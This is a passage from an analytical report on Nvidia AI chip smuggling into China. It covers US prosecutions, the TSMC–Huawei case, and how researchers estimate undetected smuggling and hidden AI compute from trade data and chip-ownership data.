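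About 500 of those records concern attempts by military units to obtain Nvidia hardware, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post-Washington export controls*. Some of the units simulate nuclear explosions, run war games or work on cyberattacks. The records therefore give unusually good information about purpose, which investigators lacked when they argued over Iraq's aluminium tubes. However, an attempt to buy hardware doesn't prove that it was delivered, and the records begin in 2019, so some of the earlier purchases may have been legal.

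The most sensitive buyers are harder to identify. The Wire China found procurement records with the purchaser's name concealed, which is generally a sign of a sensitive state-controlled organisation. China could presumably hide a large AI project in the same way, or by not publishing a procurement notice at all.

A record that names the buyer may not identify the smuggler. Yang (2026), in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*, reported that universities on a US blacklist had obtained chips. Tom's Hardware described university purchases of Super Micro servers, completed in 2025 and 2026, but could not say how the universities had got them. Tracing the route would probably require the supplier's invoices or a serial number.

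### Five American prosecutions

US prosecutors have instead started with people and companies they could charge. Between November 2025 and October 2026, they announced five main cases. Most of the table below is allegation. The exceptions are the conduct that Alan Hao Hsu and his company admitted in the Texas case and the offences Ting-Wei Sun pleaded guilty to in the Super Micro case.

| Case and announcement | Declared buyer | Route | Payments | Goods | Status |
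|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janford Realtor, Florida, November 2025 | A property company in Tampa | Malaysia and Thailand | $3.89 million wired from China | 400 A100 chips exported; two further exports stopped | Prosecutors charged four people |
| Operation Gatekeeper, Texas, December 2025 | Supposed customers in the US, Malaysia and Thailand | Singapore and Malaysia | More than $50 million from China | At least $160 million of H100s and H200s, including attempted exports | Hsu and his company pleaded guilty; prosecutors charged two other men |
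| Thai orders, March 2026 | Two companies in Thailand | Thailand, but the sales failed | More than $20 million paid to the seller | 750 servers for about $170 million, then an order for 500 more | Prosecutors charged three people |
| Super Micro, March 2026 | A company in Southeast Asia | Taiwan, then Southeast Asia | No bank transfers described | $2.5 billion of servers bought; at least $510 million diverted | One guilty plea, one not-guilty plea, one fugitive |
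| Greg Lui, California, October 2026 | Permitted end users named in false papers | Malaysia and Singapore | More than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies | More than $300 million of servers | Prosecutors charged Lui |

#### A property company with no property

Janford Realtor resembles the invented front company in the Gulf, but its supposed business was less suited to buying chips. Its name suggested property, but it never took part in a property transaction, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). Prosecutors allege that its two owners used it to buy chips from an electronics dealer in Alabama and sent them to China on false papers. Two exports succeeded between October 2024 and January 2025. Officers stopped the third and fourth, which involved ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise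 supercomputers containing H100s, as well as 50 separate H200s.

Janford should have looked odd to its bank, as a furniture company buying AI servers would. The indictment includes money laundering charges, so investigators must have obtained the payment records. The Justice Department does not say whether a bank noticed the payments before investigators did.

#### The Texas convictions

Hsu, the owner of Hao Global near Houston, pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025, and prosecutors announced the plea two months later. CyberScoop reported that court papers describe a business that ran from October 2024 to May 2025 and handled more than 7,000 chips. Money from China reached Hsu through accounts in Thailand, Malaysia and Singapore. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, he and others falsified the shipping papers. He faced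 up to ten years in prison, with sentencing set for February 2026.

The $160 million in the announcement is much more than the value of the chips that reached China, which prosecutors estimated at about $50 million. Hsu bought or tried to buy chips worth $160.8 million from a supplier in North Carolina but paid $53 million, according to Covering Katy's *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*. In the wider investigation, the authorities seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash.

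Two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, face separate allegations. Prosecutors say that Gong's workers replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, and that the export papers described the chips as generic computer parts. They allege that Yuan, who ran the US subsidiary of a Beijing technology company, helped arrange inspections of the relabelled goods and discussed a cover story to get detained equipment released.

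#### An order that the sellers questioned

The three defendants in the Thai case allegedly got no chips. In October 2023 one of them, Tommy Shad English, ordered 750 servers in the name of a Thai company. He signed a certificate that they were not going to China, and in January 2024 paid more than $20 million towards the price. The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* reports that the deal went wrong after English asked the seller to add two associates to an email discussion of the compliance review. The seller noticed that one associate's company was in China, and called it "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was in the conversation.

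In February the chipmaker tried to verify the end user in Thailand but could not, and the sale was never completed. English allegedly tried and failed again in April, with a second Thai company and 500 servers. According to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*, the unnamed seller was probably Super Micro.

These fairly simple checks worked on an order worth more than ten times all the university purchases and transshipments in *Covert Compute*. The defendants also made the checks easy by using a Thai director who did not answer his own email, a mistake that a more careful group would have avoided.

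#### The Super Micro case

Super Micro, an American server maker, fared worse when the people placing false orders allegedly included its own senior staff. Prosecutors say that co-founder and board member Wally Liaw, Taiwan office general manager Steven Chang and an outside broker named Sun told executives of a Southeast Asian company to order servers as if for its own use. The servers went from the US through Taiwan to the company's premises, where a logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes for China. The Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* says the group also prepared false records to persuade Super Micro's compliance team that the buyer was the end user.

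The company audited the buyer's stock in August 2025. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that the auditors recorded 2,107 servers. According to the indictment, the defendants had set out non-working replicas, and the real servers were already in China. The indictment also says that one auditor was away, staying with a buyer in Southeast Asia. Prosecutors say the group later prepared some of the same replicas for a visit by Commerce Department inspectors. The auditors' count did not help locate the chips, whether or not they knew about the replicas.

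In the indictment, prosecutors specifically trace at least $510 million of the Southeast Asian company's purchases to China, all in about three weeks from late April 2025. Press accounts often call this a $2.5 billion diversion, but the indictment gives that figure as the company's total purchases over 2024 and 2025. More of the $2.5 billion may well have gone to China, since prosecutors describe "massive quantities", but they gave no total.

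Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026, Freifeld reported. The plea covers four counts, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). He is due to be sentenced in September 2027 and must give evidence if prosecutors ask for it. Liaw denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026), and is due in court in May 2027. Chang remains at large in Taiwan. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro or Nvidia.

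#### Shipping companies that paid for servers

Lui owns EarthMade Computer, a reseller near Los Angeles. The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced his arrest on 1 October 2026 on charges of conspiracy to break export law, smuggling and conspiracy to launder money. Prosecutors say his shipments left the US in 2023 and 2024 with papers naming Malaysia or Singapore, because exports to those countries did not need a licence at the time. The Russian buyers of the Connecticut jig grinder had chosen Latvia for the same reason. EconoTimes reports that the Commerce Department announced in November 2026 that exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need licences unless the buyer had its headquarters in the US.

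Two Malaysian shipping companies sent EarthMade more than $176 million between January and October 2024, according to *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026). Shipping companies usually receive money for carrying goods, so a bank had some reason to ask why these two were buying so many computers. They may have been paying on behalf of a customer, but the bank would then want the customer's name.

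In one transaction Lui allegedly ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million and had them shipped to Kuala Lumpur. An official in Malaysia later heard from one of Lui's alleged partners that a buyer in China had received them. An FBI official said that Lui had allegedly sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of technology to the Chinese government, but the announcement does not identify an agency or a data centre.

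#### Adding up the cases

Faisal (2026), in *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China*, adds up the amounts from four of these cases, leaving out the Thai orders. The total appears to combine $3.89 million in payments from the Florida case, $160 million in actual and attempted exports from Texas, the $510 million from the Super Micro indictment and the $300 million from Lui's. These are different kinds of figure, so the total is less precise than it looks, and most of the $160 million never reached China.

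EconoTimes reports that in August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted nine people and alleged that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips had entered China. That is 57 percent, but only of one group of servers in a case the authorities had already found.

### The chips that TSMC made for Huawei

Smugglers can also have new chips made under another company's name. TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, stopped supplying the Chinese technology company Huawei in September 2020 because of US restrictions. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes electronic products apart, examined an Ascend 910B, an AI processor designed by Huawei, and found a chip inside that TSMC had made.

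TechInsights told TSMC, which informed the US Commerce Department. That month, Reuters reported that TSMC had stopped shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, because Sophgo had ordered a chip that matched the one in Huawei's processor. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei, directly or indirectly. The US added Sophgo to an export blacklist in January 2025.

The *Financial Times* gave TSMC more credit, reporting that it had alerted the US to a customer's order that resembled Huawei's design. Both accounts may be true, since TSMC could have rechecked its orders after hearing about the chip. Either way, TSMC had known the customer, the design and the quantity since the order arrived, and had fulfilled it.

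Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, citing government sources, wrote in March 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million of these chips for Huawei. Lennart Heim, then at the research organisation RAND, estimated nearly three million. Huawei's next processor, the 910C, uses two of them, so even the lower estimate would be enough for about a million processors.

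TechInsights needed only one finished processor to discover this. It did not need to know about Sophgo or intercept a shipment, because a processor carries physical traces of the factory that made it, even when the invoices are false. But Huawei's processor was a known product of a known company, and an examiner would have much more trouble getting a sample from a secret data centre.

### Who noticed first?

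Bank reports, trade data, company staff, informants, journalists and physical examination could each have started one of these investigations. There is often too little public evidence to tell which one did.

| Case | Earliest lead made public | What probably made the discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Janford Realtor | None | Unknown; investigators knew enough to stop the third and fourth exports |
| Operation Gatekeeper | Officers seized a shipment in Atlanta in February 2025 with wrong and misclassified shipping information | Possibly export papers, unless a tip led officers to the shipment |
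| Thai orders | The seller's questions in January 2024 and the chip maker's check in February | Company compliance staff |
| Super Micro | None | Unknown |
| Greg Lui | None with a clear date | Unknown; the statement to a Malaysian official could have been a lead or a later confirmation |
| University purchases | Public procurement records | Researchers reading records |
| 50 shipments through Asia | Trade data | Researchers reading records |
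| Megaspeed | Press reports and US scrutiny before the C4ADS study | Unclear; C4ADS's ownership research came later |
| TSMC and Huawei | A chip inside a Huawei processor | Physical examination, perhaps with help from TSMC's staff |

No public account of the five US prosecutions credits a bank report, but US law forbids banks and officials to reveal that a suspicious transaction report exists. A bank may therefore have reported the property company or the shipping companies' payments without the indictment mentioning it. The cases do show that bank records are valuable after a scheme is discovered. Prosecutors used transfers to describe four of the five schemes, and brought money laundering charges against Lui and all four Florida defendants.

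The Gatekeeper case is the one most likely to have been discovered through shipping papers. Officers seized the Atlanta shipment about four months after Hsu's exports began. According to CyberScoop, an undercover agent also watched workers relabel chips at a New Jersey warehouse, so the investigators did not rely on paperwork for long. As with the BBC China, somebody may have told them which shipment to open.

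Company staff had their clearest success in the Thai case, where they could question a customer they did not know. Their clearest failure was in the Super Micro case, where a co-founder allegedly gave the false assurances. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) recommends that chip makers verify that their products reach only authorised buyers, and that intermediaries face stronger and more consistent checks. The replicas suggest that a verification visit should at least establish that the servers work. Prosecutors filed charges two years after the failed Thai orders, but the Justice Department has not said whether those orders prompted anyone to alert the government.

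None of the announcements identifies an informant as the first source, but they quote private messages, including one in which a defendant warned another not to mention China because that would attract the US government's attention. Investigators may have got these messages from a cooperating witness or a seized phone. Sun has promised to testify and could become a source for later cases, much as the members of Khan's network who talked to the IAEA filled gaps in Libya's account.

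Prosecutions are also slow. Lui's alleged exports ended in 2024, and a grand jury indicted him in September 2026. A late conviction may still help enforce export controls by deterring other resellers, but it is less useful for finding a hidden AI project, which could have trained one or more models on the missing chips in those two years.

### Finding a smuggler and finding an AI project

All the prosecutions are of people US authorities could accuse of breaking US law, in practice sellers, brokers and exporters. To convict them, a prosecutor must prove that the chips went to China without a licence but doesn't need to name the data centre, and the announcements seldom identify the buyers more precisely than "customers in China". In the Super Micro case, the Justice Department has not named anyone who received the $510 million of servers, enough to cover between an eighth and a sixth of the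 server bill for 100,000 H100-equivalents.

The customers may have included ordinary cloud companies and AI developers with public products. These cases therefore provide little evidence about a project that hides from its own government, or about a state that breaks an agreement using chips it bought lawfully.

Journalists have come closer than prosecutors to finding where the chips end up. In November 2026 Bloomberg reported that two Chinese companies had installed Blackwell chips at a data centre in Shanghai, according to Raw Story's *Nvidia's most powerful banned chips turn up at Chinese site* (2026). According to Faisal, the server maker Gigabyte has said that servers found in Shanghai trace back to a Malaysian customer and that it does not know how they got there. An investigator who starts from an installed server can work back towards the smuggler, whereas the prosecutors who started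 from a seller mostly lost track of the goods after Southeast Asia. But the investigator first has to know which building to look in. The Shanghai site was very large, and its owners presumably had no need to hide it from the Chinese authorities.

Another group of researchers examined finished Chinese AI models and found signs of Blackwell chips in them, as Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reported the same month. This evidence connects hardware directly to an AI developer without invoices. It does not prove smuggling by itself, because the developer could have rented the chips in another country. It also requires access to the model, which a covert project could keep private.

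## How much of the AI chip traffic do the records miss?

Prosecutors, researchers and journalists in these cases could count only the chips they knew about. To estimate the rest, analysts have scaled up from known cases, compared two countries' records of the same trade, and subtracted the chips with known owners from total production. Scaling up suggests that public allegations cover a little under half of the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025, but that estimate depends heavily on a guess about how much smuggling becomes known.

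### Scaling up from known cases

For Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), Isabel Juniewicz gathered allegations from indictments and press investigations. They add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips by the end of 2025. Because some smuggling never becomes public, she estimated a higher total of 660,000, with a 90 percent chance that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. Dividing the allegations by the estimate gives the share that has become known:

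300,000 / 660,000 ≈ 45 percent at the median

300,000 / 1,600,000 ≈ 19 percent at the upper end

At the lower end, the allegations slightly exceed the estimate, which is possible because some of them may be wrong.

These percentages measure what somebody eventually reported, not what officers stopped. Juniewicz left out attempts she knew had failed, so the 300,000 are chips that were supposedly smuggled successfully. The known share would still be 45 percent even if customs officers had missed every one of them at the border.

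Two cases make up about 90 percent of the allegations. The Super Micro case contributes about 141,000 H100-equivalents, because Epoch AI counts the full $2.5 billion of purchases rather than the $510 million that prosecutors traced to China. Megaspeed contributes another 111,000. It reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at its sites, and nobody has shown publicly where the other 50,000 went. If we count only the $510 million and leave out Megaspeed, the known total falls to about 57,000, or 9 percent of the median estimate.

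Chips that reach a Chinese reseller may also go on to another country. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* identified several Chinese companies that claim to sell restricted Nvidia chips to Russia through warehouses in Hong Kong.

Epoch AI's model allows for some of these doubts. It assumes that at least half of the Super Micro servers went to China, along with anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's missing processors, and takes off roughly another 20 percent for inaccurate reporting. At the midpoints of those ranges, about 150,000 H100-equivalents remain. The model then divides what remains by the share of smuggling that it assumes has come to light. A simplified version of the calculation shows how much depends on that share:

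| Assumed share that has come to light | Implied total, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 1.5 million |
| 25 percent | 600,000 |
| 60 percent | 250,000 |
| 80 percent | 190,000 |

Epoch AI's full model gives a median of 530,000 for this method, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Its main text estimates that 10 to 80 percent of the smuggling has come to light, while a footnote gives 10 to 60 percent, but both use a central estimate of about 25 percent. That figure draws on detection rates for tax evasion (25 percent) and corporate fraud (33 percent). Juniewicz argues that the detection rate should be higher than for some other illegal trades because catching a repeat smuggler exposes earlier shipments.

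This is a reasonable argument, but nobody has measured the rate for chips, so the 45 percent is also an estimate. After the discounts, the remaining 150,000 are 23 percent of 660,000, which is close to the model's starting assumption of 25 percent. Using one rate for everything also assumes that the hidden schemes are similar to the known ones, but a scheme that moves billions of dollars' worth of servers is probably discovered more often than one that moves a few boxes.

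Juniewicz also estimated the total from sales inside China, where selling the chips is legal and many vendors advertise. *The Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and *The New York Times* found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips. She multiplied the number of vendors by the number of chips each sold in a year. For 2024, she assumed 38 to 150 vendors and 204 to 12,000 chips per vendor. Near the middle of both ranges, 75 vendors selling 1,600 chips each would have sold 120,000. The lowest figures give fewer than 8,000 chips, and the highest give 1.8 million. She then added about a fifth for buyers who import chips without a vendor. For 2024 and 2025 together, this method gave a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

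The published figure of 660,000 comes from a weighted average of the two methods' estimates. Averaging gave a narrower range than either method alone, which is justified only if their errors are largely independent. But the methods share some evidence, because five sellers appear in both lists of cases.

The vendor method comes from CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), which estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. As part of the evidence, the researchers searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips, whose advertised stock implied around 100,000 H100s. They warned that these data were probably unreliable, since sellers can exaggerate their stock and more than one can advertise the same servers.

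An analyst at ChinaTalk later extended the CNAS estimate through 2025 and arrived at 452,000 H100-equivalents for the two years. Epoch AI's total is 47 percent higher, but its count of physical chips is only 23 percent higher, because Epoch AI assumes that smugglers handled more of the newer, faster models. The three estimates are roughly the same size, but their agreement is less reassuring because they are not independent. ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure, and Epoch AI borrowed part of CNAS's method.

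### Comparing customs figures from both ends

Mirror trade statistics, which compare one country's exports with its partner's imports, don't require a guess about how much smuggling is detected. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, September 2026) compares Malaysian and Chinese figures for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference is 84 percent of the Chinese figure.

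Smugglers have more reason to lie when the goods leave Malaysia than when they arrive in China. Malaysia has required permits for shipments of American AI chips since 2025, whereas China does not forbid their sale. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes servers listed as electric components in their paperwork. If a shipment like that got through, Malaysia would record an export of components, while China might correctly record an import of servers.

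But two customs services can also disagree for innocent reasons:

| Innocent explanation | How it would create a difference | How much of the $3.2 billion it could explain |
|---|---|---|
| Freight and insurance | Import values usually include them and export values leave them out | Very little: at 10 percent, about $60 million |
| A middleman's mark-up | The exporter declares the factory price and the importer the resale price | Some: doubling Malaysia's figure would still leave $2.6 billion |
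| Timing | Servers leave in December and arrive in January | Little, over two full years |
| Sale through Hong Kong | Malaysia records Hong Kong as the destination, while China records Malaysia as the country of origin | Possibly a lot |
| Product codes | One customs service files a server as a computer, the other as a part | Possibly a lot |

The World Bank's *Malaysia Trade* values the country's exports "free on board", which excludes onward shipping costs, and its imports with freight and insurance included. Freight and insurance would have to cost more than five times as much as the servers to explain the whole difference. The mark-up is a bigger problem, because Epoch AI found that smuggled chips can resell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. If Chinese importers declared what they paid, the missing servers may have cost as little as $1.6 billion at the factory.

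Trade through Hong Kong is harder to rule out. Countries generally record imports by where the goods were made and exports by where they are going, as far as the exporter knows. *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025), from the Washington think tank AEI, points out that international statistics also treat Hong Kong and mainland China as separate. An analyst could add Malaysia's server exports to Hong Kong and see how much of the difference disappeared. That would explain the gap in the records but wouldn't show that the shipments were legal, since the American licence requirement covers Hong Kong too. Recording imports by origin can also hide smuggling, because China would normally record a server built in Taiwan as Taiwanese even if it had passed through Malaysia.

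Product codes are probably the hardest problem. The code used in TrendForce's *Malaysia's April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) covers notebook computers as well as AI servers. Trade data can mislead even without smuggling. AEI calculates that US net imports must be about 15 percent of the world's chips, but customs data show only 3 percent, presumably because many chips arrive inside finished products that have other codes.

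Data from earlier years and other trading partners could help test whether bookkeeping explains the mismatch. If the two customs services classify servers differently, the same mismatch should appear before the export controls began. If Malaysia's filing is the cause, it should also appear in Malaysia's trade with countries that face no controls. A mismatch that grew mainly in trade with China after 2022 would be much better evidence of smuggling.

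Malaysia had enough hardware to supply the missing servers. Taiwanese data reported by TrendForce show that Malaysia bought $6.45 billion of AI processors in the first four months of 2025, more than in all of 2024, though the trade code is broad and probably includes other computers. Smuggling is a likely explanation for much of the difference, because the gap is so large and false export papers would skew the figures in this direction.

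Researchers have identified shipments worth only a tiny fraction of the $3.2 billion difference. All Eyes on Wagner's *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025) found six, worth $642,060 in total. C4ADS (2026) found 50, worth about $13.4 million, or 0.4 percent of the difference. Some of those 50 went through Vietnam or India. One shipment that Malaysia intercepted in October 2026 was worth almost as much as all 50.

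Juniewicz's national totals include every server under the chosen codes, whatever chips it contained, so they do not show that C4ADS missed 99.6 percent of the smuggling.

At the server prices quoted earlier, $3.2 billion would buy about 100,000 H100-equivalents as H100 servers, or 155,000 as newer B300 servers. At black-market prices, it might buy half as many. Any of these figures could fit within Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000, since smugglers also used other countries. But the figures cover only one route, so they can't confirm the total. The comparison would also miss smugglers who file false papers at both ends and travellers who carry a few chips in a suitcase.

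### Subtracting the chips with known owners

In the Epoch AI data that Koopmanschap and Barten used in July 2026, 78 percent of the 20.2 million chips belonged to companies that Epoch AI could name. Chinese customers owned 1.12 million of the remaining 4.5 million, and everyone else owned 3.36 million. Koopmanschap and Barten call these "chips", but the unit is almost certainly H100-equivalents, since ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives Epoch AI's world total as 20 million H100-equivalents.

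Epoch AI has since put its smuggling estimate in a category of its own. Combining its published figures for the end of 2025 gives roughly this balance:

| Owner | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 14.3 million |
| CoreWeave, a cloud company | 0.85 million |
| xAI, an AI developer | 0.55 million |
| Chinese customers, through official channels | 1.1 million |
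| Chinese customers, through smuggling | 0.66 million |
| Everyone else | 2.7 million |

The 2.7 million H100-equivalents in the last row have no named owner in the balance because Epoch AI has no complete list of their owners, but most of them are probably not hidden. They include chips belonging to dozens of smaller cloud companies, such as Nebius and Lambda, which need customers to know that they exist. Epoch AI also includes government-supported national computing projects, businesses that run their own models, and scientific laboratories in this group. Tesla is in the same group on Epoch AI's charts, although it has told investors that it owns 120,000 H100-equivalents.

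Mistakes in the other rows also affect the last row, "everyone else". In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had not been subtracting Oracle's Nvidia chips properly, which had inflated that row by around 1 million H100-equivalents. The error was only about 5 percent of the world total, but one and a half times the median estimate of all smuggling to China. This method also did not detect the smuggled chips. Epoch AI took the 660,000 figure from its earlier study and assumed that those chips had not come from the largest American customers.

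Customs records provide a partial check on the smuggling estimate. In Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, they suggest that about 10 percent of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) put China's official share at just over 5 percent. Adding the median estimate for smuggling would raise that share by about 3 percentage points, closing much of the gap. But the two figures may be this close partly by chance, because the customs figures came out more than six months later and count chips by location, while the ownership figures count them by company.

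Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, a limit that holds only if none of the companies with known chips is hiding a project. That many would be enough for ten clusters of the size priced earlier.

Epoch AI cannot rule that out, because it does not follow individual chips. It starts with Nvidia's statements that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data centre revenue. Epoch AI divides that revenue among them using analysts' estimates, such as 21 percent for Microsoft, and converts the money into chips. If one of these companies moved 100,000 chips to a secret site, its share of Nvidia's revenue would not change. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has identified which buildings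 house the chips for only 15 percent of them, although it looked only for large sites.

Chips may also be used by someone other than their owner. Epoch AI assigns a cloud company's chips to that company even when someone else rents them. Its separate database, described in *AI Chip Users Documentation*, covers the computing power that leading developers use. ChinaTalk includes rented chips in its estimate of China's total supply, which is 2.8 million H100-equivalents (range 1.8 million to 4.8 million). Most of that supply comes from domestic companies and from chips that Chinese users reach through the cloud. A covert project that rented its computing power would not appear in any of the smuggling estimates.

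Estimating how many chips exist is much easier than finding out who has them. Chip companies publish their revenue, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* combines these reports with company disclosures and other evidence to estimate the number sold. Dividing revenue by an average price gives a reasonable total without identifying any customers. Nvidia often sells to server makers and distributors, and records the revenue when it delivers to them. The final buyer may not receive a server until later, and Nvidia doesn't have to name that buyer in its published accounts.

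CoreWeave is easier to trace because it is a public company. It disclosed that it had 250,000 processors and 360 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2024. For 2025 it published its power capacity but not its processor count, so Epoch AI worked out how many processors that power could run and calculated that renting them out should have earned about $4.93 billion that year. CoreWeave's actual revenue was $5.1 billion. Outsiders could not run this check on a private company that published neither its power capacity nor its revenue.

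Even a very good estimate of the total would be too imprecise to expose a single project. An error of 1 percent in 20.2 million is about 200,000 H100-equivalents, enough to hide two clusters of 100,000. The total is growing fast. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026. If the total doubles, the same 1 percent error will be enough to hide four such clusters.

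## Could a state keep its AI project out of foreign records?

Epoch AI can estimate how many AI chips exist because Nvidia and its rivals publish their revenue. A state that made its own chips, paid for them from its own treasury and installed them on its own land would leave few records that outsiders could read. Khan, Iraq and North Korea left traces abroad because they had to buy abroad, so their cases are weak evidence about a country that can supply itself. Even partial self-supply can make foreign records less revealing, as when Iraq bought rough iron for its uranium separators and finished the pieces at home.

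China is the closest to that position today. The United States designs most of the world's AI chips but relies on Taiwan to make nearly all of them. A state can also stay out of foreign records without making chips, for example by using ones it already owns. No international agreement limits AI projects yet, so the last column of the table includes what a future one might forbid.

| Situation | Records that remain | Who can see them | Does it break a rule? |
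|---|---|---|---|
| Chips made at home | Imports of chip-making machines and memory; the chip maker's accounts | Foreign suppliers and their governments; investors, if the company is listed | Not in itself, but the imports may breach export controls |
| Chips bought lawfully, then put to a secret use | The original order, payment and any export licence | The seller, its bank, the licensing authority | The purchase does not; the new use may breach a licence or a future agreement |
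| Computing power rented abroad, or held by a foreign subsidiary | Contracts, bills, usage logs, company filings | The data centre's operator, its bank, the host government | Usually not before November 2026; large rentals by Chinese companies can now require a US licence |
| Money inside a state budget or state company | Budget entries, internal transfers, tenders | Officials and auditors; outsiders, if anyone publishes them | Usually not, unless the state has promised to declare such projects |

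### Chips made at home

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies have produced AI chips equivalent to about 904,000 H100s, with a likely range of 560,000 to 1.1 million. Huawei made most of them, including about 650,000 Ascend 910C processors. A cluster equivalent to 100,000 H100s would need around 130,000 of these processors, a fifth of the 910Cs produced. China therefore has enough domestic chips for a large secret project.

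China has few of its own AI chips to spare. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei produces roughly a twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia, and they think export controls make it unlikely to catch up by 2030. In September 2026, Huawei shelved plans to sell its AI chips worldwide because it could not meet demand in China (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). A secret project would take chips from companies that were waiting for them, and those companies would notice the delay but probably not know the reason.

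Huawei's processors also rely more on foreign manufacturing than they appear to. ChinaTalk counts 600,000 Ascend 910Bs, which contain one main chip each, and enough 910Cs, which contain two, to bring the total to 1.9 million chips. TSMC unknowingly made two million or more of these chips for Huawei, in principle enough for all of the processors. Chinese factories make such chips too, so TSMC's actual share is unclear.

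Now that TSMC has stopped those deliveries, the foreign records cover items further from the finished product, namely the lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory that Chinese chip makers have had to import. An analyst can use these records to estimate how many processors China could make, but not to find out where those processors went. A machine bought years ago also keeps working without creating new import records. Koopmanschap and Barten expect a secret chip factory to remain larger and easier to find than a secret data centre, but a state could divert chips from a known factory.

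Satellite images can reveal some of what foreign records leave out. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used them with public documents to study a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. The images showed where builders had demolished villages to make room, and the study estimated that the campus could supply up to 286 megawatts to AI computing equipment. Huawei's own documents indicated what kind of servers were there. The study didn't need foreign invoices, but Huawei was not hiding the campus, so the same methods may reveal less about a covert project.

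### Chips bought lawfully and used in secret

Chinese buyers have lawfully acquired more than 460,000 H100-equivalents from foreign companies. ChinaTalk has more confidence in this figure than in its others because the sellers, mainly Nvidia, are public companies whose filings show much of the trade. About half of the total comes from 1.5 million H20s, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the export rules and sold in China until April 2025.

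An investigator with all of those invoices would know the buyers but not where the chips are now. Moving a server to another building involves no bank payment or border crossing. Inspectors in Iraq dealt with a similar problem by tagging imported machines and following them to the site that used them. Scher and Thiergart propose a comparable system for AI, in which inspectors would count the declared chips and install cameras to check that none left. Purchase records would help test whether the declaration was complete, but the inspectors would have to catch later transfers themselves.

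New licences could give investigators a better starting point, since each licence names a buyer and may restrict how the chips are used. But there may be few of them for now, because Beijing has blocked its companies from importing H200 chips, according to The Wire China.

### Computing power rented abroad

Computing power in foreign data centres is the largest part of China's supply and the hardest to count. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese users have access to about a million H100-equivalents there, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. It asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their computing power serves Chinese companies, and none would say. Some of the capacity is in large projects for ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba in Southeast Asia, where a foreign subsidiary or local partner appears in the records instead of the Chinese company.

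Company filings can reveal some of these connections. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) used an analysis by C4ADS to identify two Nvidia customers in California, RiCloud AI and Aivres, as Chinese-owned. Faisal (2026), in *CBS Investigation*, reports that the analysis drew on dozens of corporate filings and court records, and that Nvidia's accounts list sales to RiCloud as US sales. Anyone who used those accounts to count China's chips would have missed the ones sold to RiCloud.

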